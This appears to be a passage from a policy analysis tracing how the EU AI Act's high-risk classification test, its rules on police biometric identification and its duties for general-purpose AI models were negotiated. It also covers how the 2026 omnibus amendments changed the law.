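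The Commission had proposed to treat every system in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, as high-risk, which would have included a program that only sorts incoming job applications into folders. The Council and Parliament both wanted an exception for such cases, but they defined it differently.

The Council exempted systems whose output is purely accessory to a decision, and left the Commission to specify the details in an implementing act. Under Parliament's text, a system on the list would count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or in some cases to the environment. A provider that believed its system posed no such risk would have to notify the national authority, which would have three months to object.

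Spain's September compromise treated systems as high-risk by default, with an exception for harmless ones. Providers would assess their own systems against three criteria. Those claiming the exception would have to keep a record of the assessment, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in a database. Authorities could check systems at random and order corrections if a provider had misclassified its system. According to the Council of the EU, the remaining disagreement was over the criteria, where Parliament wanted to give providers more freedom than the compromise did.

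The ambassadors had given Spain a new mandate in September, but the third trilogue, in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October, ended without agreement on the test, the list of high-risk uses or the scope of the Act. Spain planned to go into the next session with the same mandate on the first two. On 24 October the negotiators agreed on how the test would work, so the mandate was apparently enough.

Article 6(3) of the final Act keeps the structure of that compromise. A system on the list escapes high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

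- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It performs a preparatory task.

A system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk. The language about influencing decisions still reflects the Council's idea of an accessory output, while the reference to significant harm is closer to Parliament's test. Parliament gave up its three-month notification procedure. Providers can therefore decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk before selling it, but they must document and register that decision.

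The governments also gave up two exemptions for small companies. Their 2022 text exempted systems that micro and small firms put into service for their own use in credit scoring and in pricing life and health insurance. Spain proposed deleting both exemptions because the effect on people's rights does not depend on the size of the company, and the final list includes neither.

### Biometric identification by police

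"Real-time" systems for remote biometric identification recognise people as they pass a camera, while "post" systems search recordings. The Commission proposed to ban police from using real-time systems in public spaces, with three groups of exceptions. The Council widened the exceptions. Parliament removed them all and extended the ban to users other than the police.

Spain's October outline kept the exceptions but narrowed them. The proposed changes, set out by the Council of the EU, are close to the final Article 5.

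| Issue | Council, December 2022 | Spain's outline, October 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding victims | Specific potential victims of any crime | Victims of abduction, human trafficking and sexual exploitation | The same groups, plus missing people |
| Preventing threats | Specific and substantial threats to critical infrastructure, life, health or safety; terrorist attacks | Imminent threats to life or safety; terrorist attacks; serious disturbances to critical infrastructure | Imminent threats to life or safety; genuine threats of a terrorist attack |
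| Finding suspects | 32 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and others with at least five | 16 types of offence | 16 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Permission | A judge or an independent administrative authority | A judge only, as one possible safeguard | A judge or an independent administrative authority |

The negotiators kept the number of offences in Spain's outline but replaced arson, and racism and xenophobia, with environmental crime and the hijacking of aircraft or ships. They also adopted several of Spain's proposed safeguards. Police must notify the authorities each time they use real-time identification, and those authorities must report to the Commission every year. A country must first pass a national law allowing its police to use it, and that law may be stricter than the Act.

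Parliament had also proposed other bans, and Spain used them to build a package. On 24 November it acknowledged the ambassadors' "very limited flexibilities" on this topic and suggested accepting a few of the bans in limited form and classifying the rejected uses as high-risk. The final law follows that plan closely. It bans the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. It also bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical and safety uses. Police may still use emotion recognition, which the law classifies as high-risk.

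For post systems, Parliament had wanted a judge to approve each targeted search and to limit such searches to serious crimes. Under Article 26(10) of the final Act, an administrative authority may also give approval, and police need no approval for the initial identification of a suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the crime. Spain had suggested in October that initial identifications be exempt.

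The governments won most of the related disputes about police powers. In an emergency, police can start using a high-risk system before it is authorised, provided they request authorisation without undue delay. Parliament had wanted to require a judge's approval but did not succeed. In 2022 the governments had deleted the Commission's power to review such authorisations. Spain offered to restore it as an alternative to the judge's approval, and the final Act includes it. Police must register their high-risk systems, but in a section of the EU database closed to the public. The exclusion for national security also survived, although it now covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes.

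The Council prevailed on the central question of whether police could use real-time identification at all. Parliament had asked for a complete ban, but it obtained much tighter exceptions than the governments had wanted.

### General-purpose AI

The Council's text on general-purpose AI dealt with finished systems. If such a system could be used for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to meet certain requirements. The Commission would adapt these requirements in an implementing act within eighteen months of the law's entry into force. A provider that in good faith excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions would be exempt.

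Parliament regulated the underlying foundation models and wrote the duties into the law itself. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check the quality of the training data, test the model's performance and security, and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used for training.

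Spain's October outline moved a long way towards Parliament's position. Every developer of a foundation model would have to document its training and testing and pass information to companies building products on it. For "very capable" models, the outline added tests by outside experts and checks by independent auditors. Widely used general-purpose systems, possibly those with 10,000 business users or 45 million end users, would face further duties. A new AI Office within the Commission would enforce the rules. The negotiators discussed these ideas on 24 October but reached no agreement.

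The talks broke down on 10 November, when Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting on foundation models because, Table.Media reported, the Spanish Presidency had no clear negotiating mandate. Spain had asked the ambassadors for their views on its outline but did not yet have authority for a text.

In November, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed codes of conduct for developers of foundation models instead of the binding rules Parliament wanted. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) lists those three countries and Spain among the governments that challenged Parliament's more rights-centred approach that autumn. Spain's inclusion is awkward because it was also chairing the Council and trying to broker the deal.

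Spain sent the ambassadors a full draft on 28 November. In its Council of the EU note, it argued that the two institutions had the same concerns but had addressed different parts of the supply chain. The draft divided general-purpose models into two classes. All developers would have to evaluate and document their models, respect copyright law and summarise their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

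A model would fall into the stricter class if training it took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic calculations), or if at least 10,000 business users in the EU had access to it. Developers could challenge the classification. The text no longer included the outside testing and independent audits from October, and developers could show compliance by following codes of practice. These changes moved the text towards the three governments' position, but the duties remained legally binding.

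The draft also kept part of the Council's original plan. General-purpose systems that people could use directly for a high-risk purpose would still have to meet requirements specified in implementing acts. Spain asked the ambassadors whether they could accept the whole arrangement, including an exemption for some open-source models.

The institutions reached a political deal on all outstanding topics on 8 December, after what Gstrein and colleagues describe as a 36-hour negotiating marathon. General-purpose AI was, by their account, one of the most controversial subjects.

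The final Act keeps Spain's two classes of model but lowers the computing threshold for the stricter class from November's 10^26 operations to 10^25. The figure of 10,000 business users became one of the criteria the Commission considers when it designates other models for that class. Developers of models in the stricter class must carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or misbehave. Other developers have lighter duties than in Spain's draft, since they must document any evaluation results but have no separate duty to evaluate their models.

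The final law dropped the Council's proposed implementing act for general-purpose systems and put duties on models directly into the text, as Parliament had wanted. The Commission can update the computing threshold through delegated acts, which either Parliament or the Council can block. Spain had proposed implementing acts, which give national governments more control. The governments' resistance is reflected mainly in the codes of practice and in the decision to reserve the heaviest duties for the most powerful models.

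### Would an earlier debate have helped?

No document or report has been found that links the November breakdown to the spring of 2023, so both the criticism that it began there and the answers to that criticism are inferences. The case for a link is that the governments did not revise their text after ChatGPT's release, entered the trilogues with rules for systems but none for foundation models, and then left Spain without a clear mandate when Parliament wanted to negotiate.

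Reopening a unanimous text before Parliament voted would have weakened the Council's negotiating position, because Parliament could have accepted any concession and then asked for more. An agreement on foundation models in the spring also might not have lasted. Opposition from France, Germany and Italy became decisive only in the autumn, when governments were considering concrete duties. Spain had time to seek a mandate on general-purpose AI after Parliament's vote, but left the subject out of its requests in July and September. So if the delay hurt the Council, much of that delay came after Sweden's term.

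The criticism is stronger if it concerns preparation rather than the mandate. A Presidency can circulate an options paper without committing the Council, as Spain did on other disputes at the end of June. A similar paper on foundation models in May, when the committees' text was available, might have revealed the disagreements between governments six months earlier. However, a leak would have shown Parliament where the Council was divided.

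### The law after the 2026 amendments

In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in the AI Act because the common standards companies needed were not ready. The EU later postponed part of the law through amendments known as the AI omnibus. Parliament approved them on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*), and they took effect on 27 July (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

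The omnibus did not change the definition of an AI system or the test in Article 6(3). That test and most duties for systems on the Annex III list will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Providers claiming the Article 6(3) exception must still register their systems, but they no longer have to include a summary of their reasons in the database. They must keep the full assessment for the authorities.

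The European Union also narrowed the term "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. A feature that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the omnibus "more cosmetic than real" and argues that it mainly bought time. That fairly describes the Article 6(3) settlement, which companies have not yet had to apply, but the new definition of a safety component could permanently remove some products from the high-risk class.

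The rule on real-time identification by police has applied since February 2025, and the omnibus did not change it. The rule on searching recordings later is in the high-risk chapter, so the omnibus delayed its start to December 2027. The EU also added two bans to the article on real-time identification, one on AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that create child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and also cover systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use.

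The duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, are unchanged too, but the omnibus changed how the Commission oversees them. The Commission no longer needs an implementing act to approve a code of practice and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The AI Office also gained exclusive authority over many AI systems developed within the same corporate group as the underlying model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep control of several sensitive areas, including systems provided by police and border authorities.
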